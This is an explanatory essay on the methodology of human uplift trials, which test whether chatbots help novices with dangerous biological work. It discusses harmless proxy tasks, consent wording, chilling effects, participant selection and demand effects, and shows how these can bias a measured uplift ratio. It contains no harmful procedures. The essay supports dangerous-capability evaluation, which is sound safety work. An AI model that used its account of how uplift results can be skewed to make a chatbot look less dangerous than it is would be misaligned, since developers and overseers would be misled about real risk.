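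These tasks show that ordinary volunteers will plan harm on paper when the grievance is familiar and the stakes are small, but not that they could imagine wanting mass casualties. Answers may also depend on participants' past behaviour and personality. Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026), in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, analysed answers to the neighbour scenario from 248 undergraduates, 82% of them women. Students who reported more past lying, hurtful acts and malicious tricks got higher combined scores for originality and malevolence, as did more narcissistic students. The full statistical model explained only about 9% of the variation in those scores, and Ceballos and colleagues caution that the questionnaire and the task overlap in content, which could inflate the link. They also cite a study of Romanian prisoners in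 which the more experienced criminals produced more malevolent ideas. If experience of wrongdoing helps people plan it, students given a malicious goal in a fictional scenario would still lack that experience.

Lie-detection experiments face a related problem, because their volunteers play people with something to hide. Gustafson and Orne (1965), in *Effects of Perceived Role and Role Success on the Detection of Deception*, wanted to explain why two earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether demonstrating the machine's accuracy beforehand affects how many lies it detects. They suspected that volunteers in the two experiments had received different cues about what was expected of them, so they made perception of the role a main variable in their own experiment with 75 students.

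### Harmless tasks as stand-ins

The invented laboratory can use any of the four framings only because its task is harmless. An openly dangerous task would reveal the purpose, as in OpenAI's study. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless stand-ins, which they call proxy tasks, for the more basic reason that measuring people's performance on real weapons work would be unethical and dangerous to security.

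Performance on a proxy may not predict performance on the task of concern. People doing cell culture, for instance, can check their progress by looking at the cells. In much malicious work, the methods are obscure and people may not be able to check whether an answer is right. A chatbot's confident mistakes would then be harder to catch, so uplift on the proxy could overestimate uplift on the real task. It could also underestimate it, if the real task depends more on the kind of planning and searching that chatbots excel at.

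Vaccaro and colleagues propose to check proxies by describing every task with 18 numbers. These cover the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the resources it needs and the risks it carries. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score, *S*. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. The result would be a curve for the probability that a proxy is valid:

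*P*(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β₀* + *β₁S*))

Here *β₀* and *β₁* are constants that researchers would have to estimate from data. As an illustration, Vaccaro and colleagues compare designing a procedure for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that could serve good or harmful ends. They get a similarity of 0.78 and, with assumed constants of 0.75 and 1.59, a 0.88 probability that the proxy counts as valid. This result should not reassure anyone about existing proxies, because with the same constants a proxy with zero similarity to the target would still have a 0.68 probability of counting as valid.

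The example also sets a low standard of validity. It requires a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, so one may explain as little as 6% of the variation in the other. Elsewhere in the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks before anyone extends its results to dissimilar ones.

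Validating a proxy task requires measuring uplift on the target task, which the proxy was meant to avoid. Researchers can partly test the approach by checking whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on another, as Vaccaro and colleagues advise, but applying the result to the dangerous task remains an extrapolation.

The 18 numbers also don't reflect what participants believe the task is for. All four versions of the cell culture assignment would have the same description, so they would be equally similar to any given target and this method would treat them as a single proxy. But a novice writing for next year's students may search for different things, ask the chatbot different questions and hand in a different procedure than one writing for an imagined weapons group.

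## Does knowing the purpose change how hard people work and what they hold back?

Researchers could answer this question directly by running an uplift study in which they tell half the volunteers the full purpose and the other half only a general one. None of the studies described above did this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from online piecework, school tests, internet traffic and surveys, where people differed in how much they knew about why they were doing something or who might be watching. Each finding applies to uplift studies only to the extent that those people's situation resembled a volunteer's.

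### Effort

In the closest experiment on effort, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They told one randomly chosen group that the work would help medical researchers identify tumour cells. They gave a second group no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". They gave the third group no purpose either, and warned them that nobody would keep their work. Everyone did the same task at the same rates of pay, and none of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

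| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked precisely | Average hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps medical researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| No purpose, and nobody will keep the work | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

In Chandler and Kapelner's image-labeling study, knowing the medical purpose made workers more likely to start and to keep going, but had no clear effect on their accuracy. In the main analysis, the accuracy gain shrinks to less than one percentage point, well within chance. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labeled about as many images as those told no purpose, but less carefully.

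The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stated purpose. Workers in the medical group also received thanks, and they heard words such as "tumor" 16 times before they labelled anything. Some of the other workers assumed a purpose of their own, such as one who reported thinking the "objects" were cells, and this would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The medical purpose seems to have been a cover story, since the workers saw doctored images that all looked alike. The experiment therefore shows how people work when they believe in a purpose, whether or not it is true.

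An uplift trial depends heavily on the kind of persistence that increased here. In discussing how many participants a study needs, Romero-Severson and colleagues imagine a highly dedicated wrongdoer with only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. Such a person has about a 90% chance of still trying after ten failures, compared with about 35% for a volunteer with a 10% chance of giving up each time. A framing that makes volunteers slightly more willing to start again could therefore change how many of them reach the pass mark.

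But almost everyone approves of helping cancer researchers, and Chandler and Kapelner doubt that their results extend easily to longer-term employment. Their experiment is good evidence that people work longer for a purpose they value, but it can't show whether participants value the purpose of a misuse study.

Research on school and university testing suggests how much effort can matter. In *Low Examinee Effort in Low-Stakes Assessment*, Wise and DeMars (2005) reviewed studies of tests with no consequences for the people taking them. Across a dozen studies, motivated students scored an average of 0.59 standard deviations higher than unmotivated ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average motivated student would outscore about 72% of the unmotivated group.

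An uplift study is also a test without consequences for its volunteers, unless their pay depends on the result. The comparison works best for written tasks, because a laboratory technique can fail however hard someone tries. The motivation in those studies did not come from learning the test's purpose, so the figure shows how much a large change in effort could affect scores, but not whether disclosure would cause such a change.

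Wise and DeMars explain effort partly by how likely people think they are to succeed and partly by how much they value succeeding. Disclosing the purpose should mostly affect how much they value it. A novice in the invented study may take more care over her cells because the results will help decide which safeguards a chatbot needs, or she may be reluctant to help show that untrained people can do dangerous work. Few people would spoil a culture on purpose, but someone with mixed feelings might stop after a second contaminated culture when she would otherwise have started a third.

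Volunteers who hold back because they worry about misuse are partly misunderstanding the study, since holding back could hide a real danger. If they care about safety, they should do their best, but a consent form that only states the danger doesn't tell them this. The effect of disclosure may therefore depend on whether the researchers also explain how they will use a high or low result.

### What pay does to both reactions

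A bonus for success gives everyone a reason to succeed, regardless of the study's purpose. It should weaken both reactions, because people who find the purpose inspiring would have tried hard anyway, and people who find it troubling would lose money by stopping early. An hourly wage has less effect, because a reluctant participant can attend every session without making another attempt. Hong and colleagues paid both an hourly wage and a bonus for success.

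Knowing a study's purpose may still affect how hard people work when they are paid. Chandler and Kapelner paid workers by the image, starting at ten cents and falling to two, and those who knew the medical purpose still did more. The sums were tiny, though, and a bonus worth several days' wages might make the purpose matter much less.

A bonus also affects when people stop working. Sixteen of Chandler and Kapelner's workers quit when they had earned exactly one dollar. A participant whose bonus depends on a pass mark may likewise lose interest once she reaches it. This doesn't matter if the study counts only passes, but it would distort a measure of how good the results are. If she knows the full purpose, she may also dislike being paid extra to show that causing harm is easy.

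Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that pay could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but they warn that it could also attract people who come for the money and approach the experiment differently. They also say pay should not be so high that participants feel coerced or indebted. Even if pay made participants as motivated as a malicious actor, it would not give them the same aim.

### Searches that people stop making

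Participants can work hard and still avoid a search or a question to the chatbot because it might look bad. The best-known evidence on this kind of self-censorship comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but public knowledge of it changed that month, so the episode resembles a disclosure experiment without a control group.

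*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked weekly Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Almost 6,000 crowd workers each rated one term for how likely searching for it was to cause trouble with various people, including the US government. After the revelations about NSA surveillance, searches for terms with above-average government ratings fell by roughly 10%, with a larger fall in the United States than elsewhere. In the other countries, people also searched less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend. Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* gives "anthrax" as an example of a term that might cause trouble with the government and "eating disorder" as one that might cause trouble with a friend.

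Two checks support the result. Marthews and Tucker found no such fall when they ran the analysis on the same date in 2012, which counts against a seasonal explanation, and the result held when they accounted for the amount of news coverage. The size of the fall is less certain, because Google publishes a relative index rather than search counts, and *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, gives the same study's effect as 5%.

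On average, raters also scored the terms' likelihood of causing trouble with the government at only 1.55 on a scale from one to five, so a term could count as sensitive even if raters thought trouble unlikely. People seem to have reacted to quite a mild risk, which matters for uplift studies with harmless tasks, where no single question looks very dangerous.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as dirty bombs and nuclear enrichment. He fitted one trend line to the views before June 2013 and another to the views afterwards, and measured the gap between the lines at that point. Views dropped immediately by almost 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which drew enormous numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 20%, and readership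 went from growing by about 30,000 views a month to shrinking by about 33,000.

Penney then compared the 31 articles that raters found most sensitive with 25 articles on security agencies and related subjects, which people had less reason to avoid. The sensitive articles lost more than a quarter of their views, while the comparison articles lost about 1,100 views in total, no more than chance would produce.

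The Signpost points out that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the long decline, but it does not easily explain a sudden drop in one month, or why the articles on security agencies did not show the same drop.

The study later became evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the National Security Agency. Replying for the government, Salzberg argued in the *Salzberg Declaration* that Penney's comparison data were unsuitable and that nothing tied the drop to the programme in dispute rather than to other disclosures or mistaken press reports. Penney answered in his *Second Penney Declaration* that Salzberg had misunderstood the design. For uplift studies, the objection about the programme hardly matters, because the question is whether people who feel watched avoid dangerous-looking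 subjects, whoever is watching. The objection to the comparison data is more serious, because without a fair comparison, some other event in June 2013 cannot be ruled out as the cause of the drop.

Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* reviews this research and concludes that surveillance has a "meaningful chilling effect". The two main studies agree on the direction of the effect, but they are not fully independent because they examine the same event and draw sensitive subjects from the same government list. There is good evidence that publicity about surveillance led some people to avoid some subjects for a time, but weaker evidence of how many people did so, because both studies count searches or page views rather than individuals.

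### Would volunteers hold back in the same way?

A web user can skip an article on dirty bombs without losing anything. A participant in an uplift study has a task that an institution asked her to finish, so she has more reason to make the search and a good excuse if anyone asks. Both should make her hold back less than the public did in 2013. But researchers watch her much more closely. Those who log the chatbot conversations, as Zhang and colleagues did, usually know who typed what.

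Disclosing the purpose changes what the record might seem to show, though not how closely the researchers watch. A question about keeping cells alive that looks innocent in a study of AI in laboratory work could look like evidence of progress toward a weapon in a study of biological weapons. This may affect chatbot users more than search users, because a chatbot gives better help to people who explain what they are trying to do. If so, disclosure would suppress useful questions more in the AI arm than in the internet-only arm.

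A real wrongdoer has reasons for caution too, since the company that runs the chatbot may be able to read his conversations. Some self-censorship in a study is therefore realistic. But a wrongdoer still needs the answer, so he will probably rephrase his question or look elsewhere, while a volunteer can just skip the question.

Researchers would find it hard to see when participants hold back, because the log doesn't include questions they never asked. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to record how participants interact with the AI and to avoid inferring what they think or feel. That is sensible for scoring, but an observer who followed this advice could not tell whether a participant was afraid to ask or had run out of ideas.

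Promising confidentiality to encourage openness can make people warier. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992), in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys*, found that people who received elaborate assurances expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part, apparently because they took the precautions as a sign of risk. A later review by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) found that assurances did improve response when the questions were sensitive.

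The two findings fit together if a promise helps people who already have something to worry about but alarms people who don't. OpenAI's participants faced openly dangerous questions, so a detailed promise would probably have reassured them. In the invented study, a page about encryption and legal protection could make participants suspect that growing harmless cells is not as innocent as it looks. A short promise would be safer there, provided it is accurate about who will see the logs.

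### Fuller consent forms

In the 1970s, as American rules on consent became stricter, researchers began to test whether informing participants changed their results. The answers differed widely.

The largest change came in an experiment on verbal conditioning, in which participants made up sentences and the experimenter said something approving whenever a sentence began with "I" or "we". Resnick and Schwartz (1973), in *Ethical Standards as an Independent Variable in Psychological Research*, explained the whole procedure to some participants beforehand. The uninformed participants used those words more and more, as is usual in such experiments, while the informed participants came to use them less.

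Earlier experiments had shown that people do worse on tasks after hearing unpredictable noise, but the effect disappeared once participants signed newly required consent forms. In *Effects of Federal Human Subjects Regulations on Data Obtained in Environmental Stressor Research*, Gardner (1978) used the consent procedure with only some participants and found the after-effect only in those who had not gone through it. He attributed this to the form telling people they could leave at any time, which gave them a sense of control over the noise and made it less stressful.

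In *Informed Consent* (1978), Singer reported a national survey with questions on subjects such as drinking, drug use and sex. Before the interview, some people received a much fuller description of its content than others. The fuller description made no significant difference to how many people agreed to take part or how many questions they left unanswered. Asking for a signature did reduce participation, and a promise of confidentiality led people to skip fewer of the sensitive questions.

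The three results differ because the information affected participants in different ways. Resnick and Schwartz's participants learned exactly which response the experimenter was trying to produce, and they could withhold it by choosing another word. Gardner's consent form changed the experience under study, since feeling free to leave made the noise easier to bear. Singer's respondents learned only what they would have found out from the questions a few minutes later, which did not change the true answers about their own lives.

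An uplift study with openly dangerous questions is most like Singer's survey, because the task reveals the subject anyway. A fuller consent form should change little except who takes part. In a trial with harmless tasks, the form may be the only place participants can learn of the danger, so its wording could matter more.

Resnick and Schwartz's result applies only partly to such a trial. A novice can't grow healthy cells just by deciding to, as she could begin a sentence with "they", but she can stop trying or leave a question unasked. Disclosure can therefore lower her performance more easily than raise it. Gardner's result is a reason for caution when comparing consent forms. If the form that discloses the danger also includes more about the right to leave, either addition could cause a difference in results.

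### Who enrols and who leaves

Disclosing a study's purpose can change its result by changing who takes part, even if it changes nobody's behaviour during the study. Penney guarded against this when he recruited 415 people to rate how sensitive his Wikipedia topics were. He disclosed only a general purpose, advertising the questionnaire as an "Online Information Study" so that people with strong views on surveillance would not be especially likely to sign up.

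Suppose that half of the volunteers in the invented study are keen and half are casual. Among the keen, 30% succeed with the internet and 60% with AI. Among the casual, 10% and 20% do. Together they produce the study's overall rates of 20% and 40%. The laboratory now switches to the full-purpose form, which puts off half of the casual volunteers and none of the keen ones. Keen volunteers then make up two-thirds of the sample, and the success rates become about 23% and 47%. The difference between the arms has grown from 20 percentage points to 23, although each person performs exactly as before. If the form had put off half of the keen volunteers instead, the difference would have fallen to about 17 points. (The uplift ratio stays at 2 in both cases, but only because it is 2 for both kinds of volunteer.)

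It is hard to predict how disclosing the purpose would change who enrols in a real study. A recruitment notice that mentions biological weapons might attract people who worry about AI, including some who have read a lot about it and use it unusually well. It might also put off people who fear their names will end up on a list, or who need a visa or a security clearance. Anyone who enrols after reading the notice is at least willing to work near a dangerous subject, as a wrongdoer would be, but that willingness is weak evidence of skill or persistence.

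The consequences also depend on when people leave. If they read the purpose and decline before random assignment, both arms lose the same kinds of people, so the comparison remains fair but applies to a narrower population. If they learn the purpose after assignment, for instance when a chatbot refuses to answer, more people may leave one arm than the other, and those who remain may no longer be comparable.

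Chandler and Kapelner's workers learned the purpose of their work, or that it had none, after being assigned to groups, so this information could affect who dropped out. More people dropped out of the group whose work would be discarded. Chandler and Kapelner presume that these people would have labelled images far less accurately than those who stayed, in which case the true effect on accuracy would be larger than the one they measured. When they measured the amount of work, they avoided this problem by counting everyone assigned, including those who labelled nothing. An uplift study can do the same by counting everyone who leaves as a failure. This keeps the arms comparable, but it records a skilled participant who quits because she dislikes the purpose in the same way as one who could not do the task.

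Readers can judge the effect of selection only if a study reports what people knew when they signed up. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. When a test compares AI with people, they ask for a description of the sample and how the testers recruited it and elicited its performance. The main standard is for automated tests, and its summary checklist doesn't mention the purpose given to participants. But a full account of recruitment in an uplift study would include the wording of the advertisement, because many people who dislike a study's purpose will never reach the consent form.

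## Do participants guess the hypothesis, and does that bias the measured uplift?

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne warned that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) recounts his view that participants use the recruitment notice, the study materials and the behaviour of the staff to work out what the researchers expect, and then act in a way that confirms it. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics, and a change in behaviour that results from them is a demand effect. This is a serious worry because a demand effect can look exactly like the finding the researchers hoped for.

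A demand effect can occur only if participants notice the hypothesis, want to confirm or defeat it, and are able to do so. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) takes a similar list from Corneille and Lush and adds that noticing the hypothesis does not always change what people do.

A small model in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), shows how the three combine. A participant chooses an action *a*, such as how much money to give away or how hard to work, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

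*v*(*a*) + *a* × *φ* × *E*[*h*]

Here *v*(*a*) is how much she values the action for her own reasons. *E*[*h*] is her belief about what the researchers want, which runs from −1 (she is certain they want a low action) to 1 (she is certain they want a high one). *φ* is how much she cares about pleasing them, and it is negative if she would rather defy them. If she has no idea what they want, or doesn't care, the second term is zero and she behaves naturally. Otherwise she moves away from her natural choice, and further if she loses little by doing so.

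The model assumes that a participant can choose any action. This assumption fits a game about giving away money better than a laboratory task, where it is far easier to do worse on purpose than to do better. Most demand effects in an uplift study should therefore come from participants who try less hard.

The direction of the bias depends on which arm's participants hold back. Suppose that in the invented study, one in ten of the internet-only participants who would have succeeded holds back to help the researchers show that AI matters. Success in that arm falls from 20% to 18%, and the uplift ratio rises from 2 to about 2.2. If instead one in ten of the AI-arm participants who would have succeeded holds back to make AI look harmless, success in that arm falls from 40% to 36%, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

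### Guessing that AI should help, and guessing that the study measures danger

Participants in an uplift study may guess that the researchers expect AI to help, that the researchers are measuring a danger, or both. A cover framing can hide only that the study is measuring a danger.

Uplift studies are unusually transparent because participants can tell from the laptops that the study compares working with and without AI. Mummolo and Peterson point out that in a typical survey experiment each respondent sees only one version of the questions and would have to work out that others exist. A novice in the invented study would know about both arms whether the researchers had told her about an outbreak, next year's students or a biological weapon. If the belief that AI should help biases the result, it will do so under every framing, so that risk is not a reason to conceal the purpose.

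The risk-assessment purpose is easier to hide, at least for a while. Mummolo and Peterson asked respondents to pick the hypothesis of an experiment they had just completed from a list of six or seven. Of those given no extra information, 33% chose correctly, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. De Quidt and colleagues cite a study by Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) in which participants' ability to guess the hypothesis varied across three tasks but was mostly low.

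Tabach's own experiment comes closer to an uplift study. He had 21 volunteers write short opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, and warned about half of them that software would scan the result for signs of AI. He told all of them that the study was about how people use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than his real question about the warning. At the end he asked what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed. Participants who are told only a general purpose can therefore complete two 15-minute tasks without guessing the specific question, but they might guess it over eight weeks in a laboratory, where they could compare notes with colleagues.

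Participants can learn that a study measures whether AI makes dangerous work easier without learning which result the researchers hope for, and they would need to know that to please the researchers. They may suppose that a company testing its own model hopes for low uplift and that a campaign group hopes for high uplift. Two studies whose consent forms differ only in the organization named could then produce opposite demand effects.

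A participant may also have her own preferences about the study's findings. De Quidt and colleagues distinguish these from the wish to please researchers, and give the example of a respondent who misreports her income so that she will qualify for a programme. Someone who tries less hard because she doesn't want to show that beginners can do dangerous work is acting on the same kind of preference. Most experiments on demand effects were not designed to measure such preferences.

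### When expectation changes performance

Participants' belief that AI should help can change their performance even if they aren't trying to please the researchers. A participant with a chatbot may persist because she expects the next answer to solve her problem, while one without it may feel she got the worse assignment. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed such expectancy effects as a consequence of participants knowing they are using AI. The measured uplift may then partly reflect what participants think AI can do.

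The practitioners had only partial remedies. Researchers can hide who had AI from the people who score or analyse the results, which prevents biased scoring but doesn't change participants' expectations. In their table of problems and solutions, Paskov and colleagues list only further analysis after data collection as a solution to expectancy effects. Researchers might, for example, estimate uplift separately for different kinds of participant, or read the chat logs to see how people used the model. Paskov and colleagues class expectancy effects as a problem that earlier trials also faced but that the standard remedies can't adequately solve for LLMs. They don't say how many of the 16 practitioners raised it.

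Researchers can treat expectation either as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use AI. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about pay. Employees outside the laboratory also respond to what an employer seems to want, so a researcher interested in the whole effect of a pay rise may not want to remove that response.

For a misuse study, the right choice may differ between the arms. A real wrongdoer who uses a chatbot also expects it to help, so any extra persistence from that expectation is part of the uplift. Disappointment in the internet-only arm is different, because a person planning an attack with a search engine has not been randomly denied a chatbot. If 40% of the AI arm succeeded and disappointment lowered success in the internet-only arm from 20% to 16%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.5, even though the AI was no more useful. In Hong and colleagues' surveys,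 participants without LLMs grew more convinced over time that they were missing something, which suggests that the risk is real.

The same conviction may tempt people in the comparison group to cheat by using AI. One practitioner expected cheating to matter much more in uplift studies than in drug trials, where patients who don't receive the drug usually can't get it. Paskov and colleagues add that strong incentives to perform well make participants' motivation more realistic but may also push the comparison group towards forbidden tools. In the invented example, if a quarter of the internet-only arm secretly used a chatbot and did as well as the AI arm, the internet-only success rate would rise to 25% and the ratio would fall to 1.6. Expecting AI to help can therefore bias the result in either direction.

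### What happens when researchers reveal the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested Orne's worry by telling some participants the hypothesis. They repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one, respondents chose between news items from sources such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer a source friendly to their own party. Some respondents read nothing about the aim, some read a hint, and some read the full hypothesis. In another survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses. The researchers then compared the size of each experiment's effect between people who were told the hypothesis and people who were not.

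Revealing the hypothesis made no detectable difference. In the one borderline result, informed respondents were slightly less likely to confirm the hypothesis about news, which is the opposite of what Orne predicted. This result did not recur in a second survey.

To find out whether participants were unwilling or unable to confirm the hypothesis, Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them 25 cents for answers that supported it. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with a democracy and by about five in one about welfare. On a different survey panel, the bonus changed nothing. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that respondents are largely unable to produce demand effects. The Mechanical Turk respondents, however, seem to have been able to produce them and merely not inclined to, because they changed their answers once they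 had a reason to. The panel's result is hard to interpret, since many of its members failed to identify the hypothesis even after reading it.

Inattention is also the main objection to the study as a whole. A 2019 blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, contrasts Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring conclusion with Sood's argument that demand effects fail to appear only because respondents aren't concentrating. People who spend weeks on a laboratory task are likely to know far more about their study than survey respondents do.

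De Quidt and colleagues used stronger signals in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, including games about sharing money, choices about risk and a task requiring real effort. With the weak signal, participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. With the strong signal, they read that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less.

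| Gap between people asked for more and people asked for less | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tasks | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Smallest | Close to zero | 0.23 |
| Largest | 0.29 | 1.06 |

People doing the effort task without performance pay responded least to the weak signal. This is encouraging for uplift studies, which also depend on effort. But the strong signal did affect effort. The researchers estimated that participants in this task valued pleasing them as much as a 20% increase in the rate of pay.

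In an earlier draft of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) found that about 5% of participants were strict "defiers", who did the opposite of what the researchers asked, so a small average effect may conceal responses in both directions. They also found some evidence that attentive participants responded more strongly, which supports Sood's objection. In their model, instructions such as "there are no right or wrong answers" help only partly, because participants weigh them against every other cue about what the researchers want. Asking everyone in an uplift study to do their best regardless of the study's purpose could also help only partly.

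Other experiments have mostly found that signaling what researchers expect has little effect on participants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gave 2,254 participants explicit cues about the researchers' expectations and found no evidence that the cues biased the results. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested how far an ill-intentioned researcher could distort a finding by pushing the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. Strong signals to laboratory participants and two online groups never eliminated or reversed an effect, but they did produce some false positives in tests for the precise absence of an effect in larger online groups. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the impact is likely to be limited and that good design is normally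 enough to deal with it.

These results are easier to reconcile with one another than with the older laboratory work. Stating a hypothesis gives people information, asking for a favour gives them a motive, and a bonus gives them a stronger one, so responses should grow in that order. They broadly do. In the older work, Resnick and Schwartz's informed participants sat in a room with the experimenter and resisted his cues. Mummolo and Peterson themselves consider demand effects unlikely in online surveys, because the most important cues in a laboratory come from contact with staff. An eight-week bench trial involves a lot of such contact. Keeping staff from knowing who has AI, as Hong and colleagues mostly did, removes part of the risk of demand effects, because staff then can't encourage one arm more than the other.

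Knowing that someone is watching is different from knowing the hypothesis. Tabach cites a 2014 review by McCambridge and colleagues that covered 19 studies and found no single observer effect, so research teams have no standard correction to apply. Whether observation matters probably depends on what people are doing and what they fear the observer will think, and the stated purpose of an uplift study affects both.

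The survey evidence therefore weakens one argument for concealment, that volunteers who know the hypothesis will try to confirm it. If people won't change a survey answer to please a researcher, few will spend extra weeks at a lab bench to do so. But answering questions about welfare policy doesn't make people wonder whether they are helping to make a weapon, so the surveys are weak evidence about participants who dislike what a study measures. A cover story may also be useful for reasons unrelated to demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson mention an experiment in which McConnell and colleagues told paid copy-editors that a text came from a new software company's website. The workers had to believe the job was real because the researchers were measuring how many errors they corrected.

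### How unequal changes bias the ratio

Suppose that disclosing the purpose of the invented study makes everyone less persistent, and success falls by a fifth in both arms. The internet-only arm goes from 20% to 16% and the AI arm from 40% to 32%. The AI arm's success rate is still twice the internet-only arm's, but the difference between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16.

Now suppose that the AI arm loses two fifths of its successes instead of one fifth, because the researchers log every chat and participants avoid questions that might look bad on the record. The rates are then 16% and 24%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is eight points. A developer reading this result would think the chatbot considerably less dangerous, even though it is as capable as before.

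The general rule follows from the definition of the ratio. Let *k₁* be the share of its success rate that the AI arm keeps after disclosure, and *k₀* the share that the internet-only arm keeps. The measured ratio *U′* is then:

*U′* = (*k₁* × *p₁*) / (*k₀* × *p₀*) = (*k₁* / *k₀*) × *U*

If both arms keep the same share, *k₁* / *k₀* is 1 and the measured ratio is correct, however large the loss. Unequal shares bias it, as in the example with logged chats, where *k₁* is 0.6 and *k₀* is 0.8, so the measured ratio is three quarters of the true one.

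De Quidt and colleagues show that the measured difference between two arms equals the true difference, plus the demand effect in one arm, minus the demand effect in the other. The measured difference in success rates is therefore correct only if demand effects change both arms by the same number of percentage points. In their example, a man would naturally give away $4 of $10 in either version of a game. In one version he senses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5, and in the other he senses that she wants selfishness and gives nothing. The measured effect is $5, although the true effect is zero. Assigning people to the versions at random doesn't prevent this error, because the versions themselves create the different beliefs.

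| Effect of disclosure on success | AI arm | Internet-only arm | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 2 | 20 points |
| Both arms lose a fifth | 32% | 16% | 2 | 16 points |
| AI arm loses two fifths, internet-only arm a fifth | 24% | 16% | 1.5 | 8 points |
| Both arms lose five points | 35% | 15% | 2.3 | 20 points |
| Only the internet-only arm loses a fifth | 40% | 16% | 2.5 | 24 points |

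Whether both arms lose the same proportion of their successes depends on who gives up. If one in five participants gives up regardless of ability, each arm loses a fifth of its successes and the uplift ratio stays the same. If only a few talented participants give up, and they would have succeeded with or without AI, each arm loses the same number of percentage points and the uplift ratio rises. The odds ratio, which Zhang and colleagues report, is less robust to a proportional loss than the uplift ratio. It falls from about 2.7 to 2.5 when both arms lose a fifth of their successes.

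Disclosure can change the ratio even if it reduces effort equally in both arms. Suppose everyone in the invented study makes up to three attempts, with the same chance of success on each attempt within an arm, and disclosure reduces this to two. The rates fall to about 29% and 14%, and the ratio rises only from 2 to 2.1. But if the original rates were 90% and 45%, they would fall to about 78% and 33%, and the ratio would rise to 2.4. Losing the third attempt removes a smaller share of the successes in the AI arm, because most people with AI succeed by the second. Researchers who find that effort fell equally in both arms therefore can't conclude that the ratio is unaffected, particularly when success is common.

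The main reason to expect unequal changes is the chatbot. A warning or a visible log could lead to unequal compliance with instructions on using AI, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to a trial's ability to show what the AI caused. Tabach's experiment is a small test of this. He measured how closely each submission matched the chatbot's own text on a scale from zero to one. The average was 0.953 among writers who expected a scan and 0.978 among the rest, so both groups mostly pasted what the chatbot wrote. However, when judges compared one text from each group, they picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The analysis treats the 1,999 judgements as independent, but they concern only 41 texts, so a few convincing writers could account for the result. The writers also faced no penalty and wrote about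 remote work, so the experiment offers little guidance on how people behave when a log might connect them with a weapon.

The results from de Quidt and colleagues can suggest how large the bias could be. If performance in the invented study follows a bell curve, participants pass by exceeding a fixed mark, and disclosure lowers performance only in the AI arm, then a fall of 0.13 standard deviations, the average gap under the weak signal, would reduce success in that arm from 40% to about 35% and the ratio to about 1.75. A fall of 0.23, the smallest gap under the strong signal, would reduce the ratio to about 1.6. A fall of 0.6, the average under the strong signal, would reduce success to about 20% and eliminate the uplift. Each figure is a pessimistic estimate for its signal, because it applies the whole gap between people asked for more and people asked for less to a single arm. A consent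 form that states the danger doesn't ask for a favour, so it should create a weaker demand than any of these signals. But it could also give participants a moral reason to hold back, which none of the signals did.

Small biases matter most when the measured uplift is small. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, people who guess the hypothesis might inflate an effect by two or three percentage points. When they subtracted three points from 40 effects in other survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance. Three points would barely change the interpretation of a study that found a 20-point gap, but it is more than twice the gap that Hong and colleagues found on their core sequence. But for bias to make a true doubling of the success rate look like no uplift, it would have to halve the AI arm's success rate relative to the internet-only arm's.

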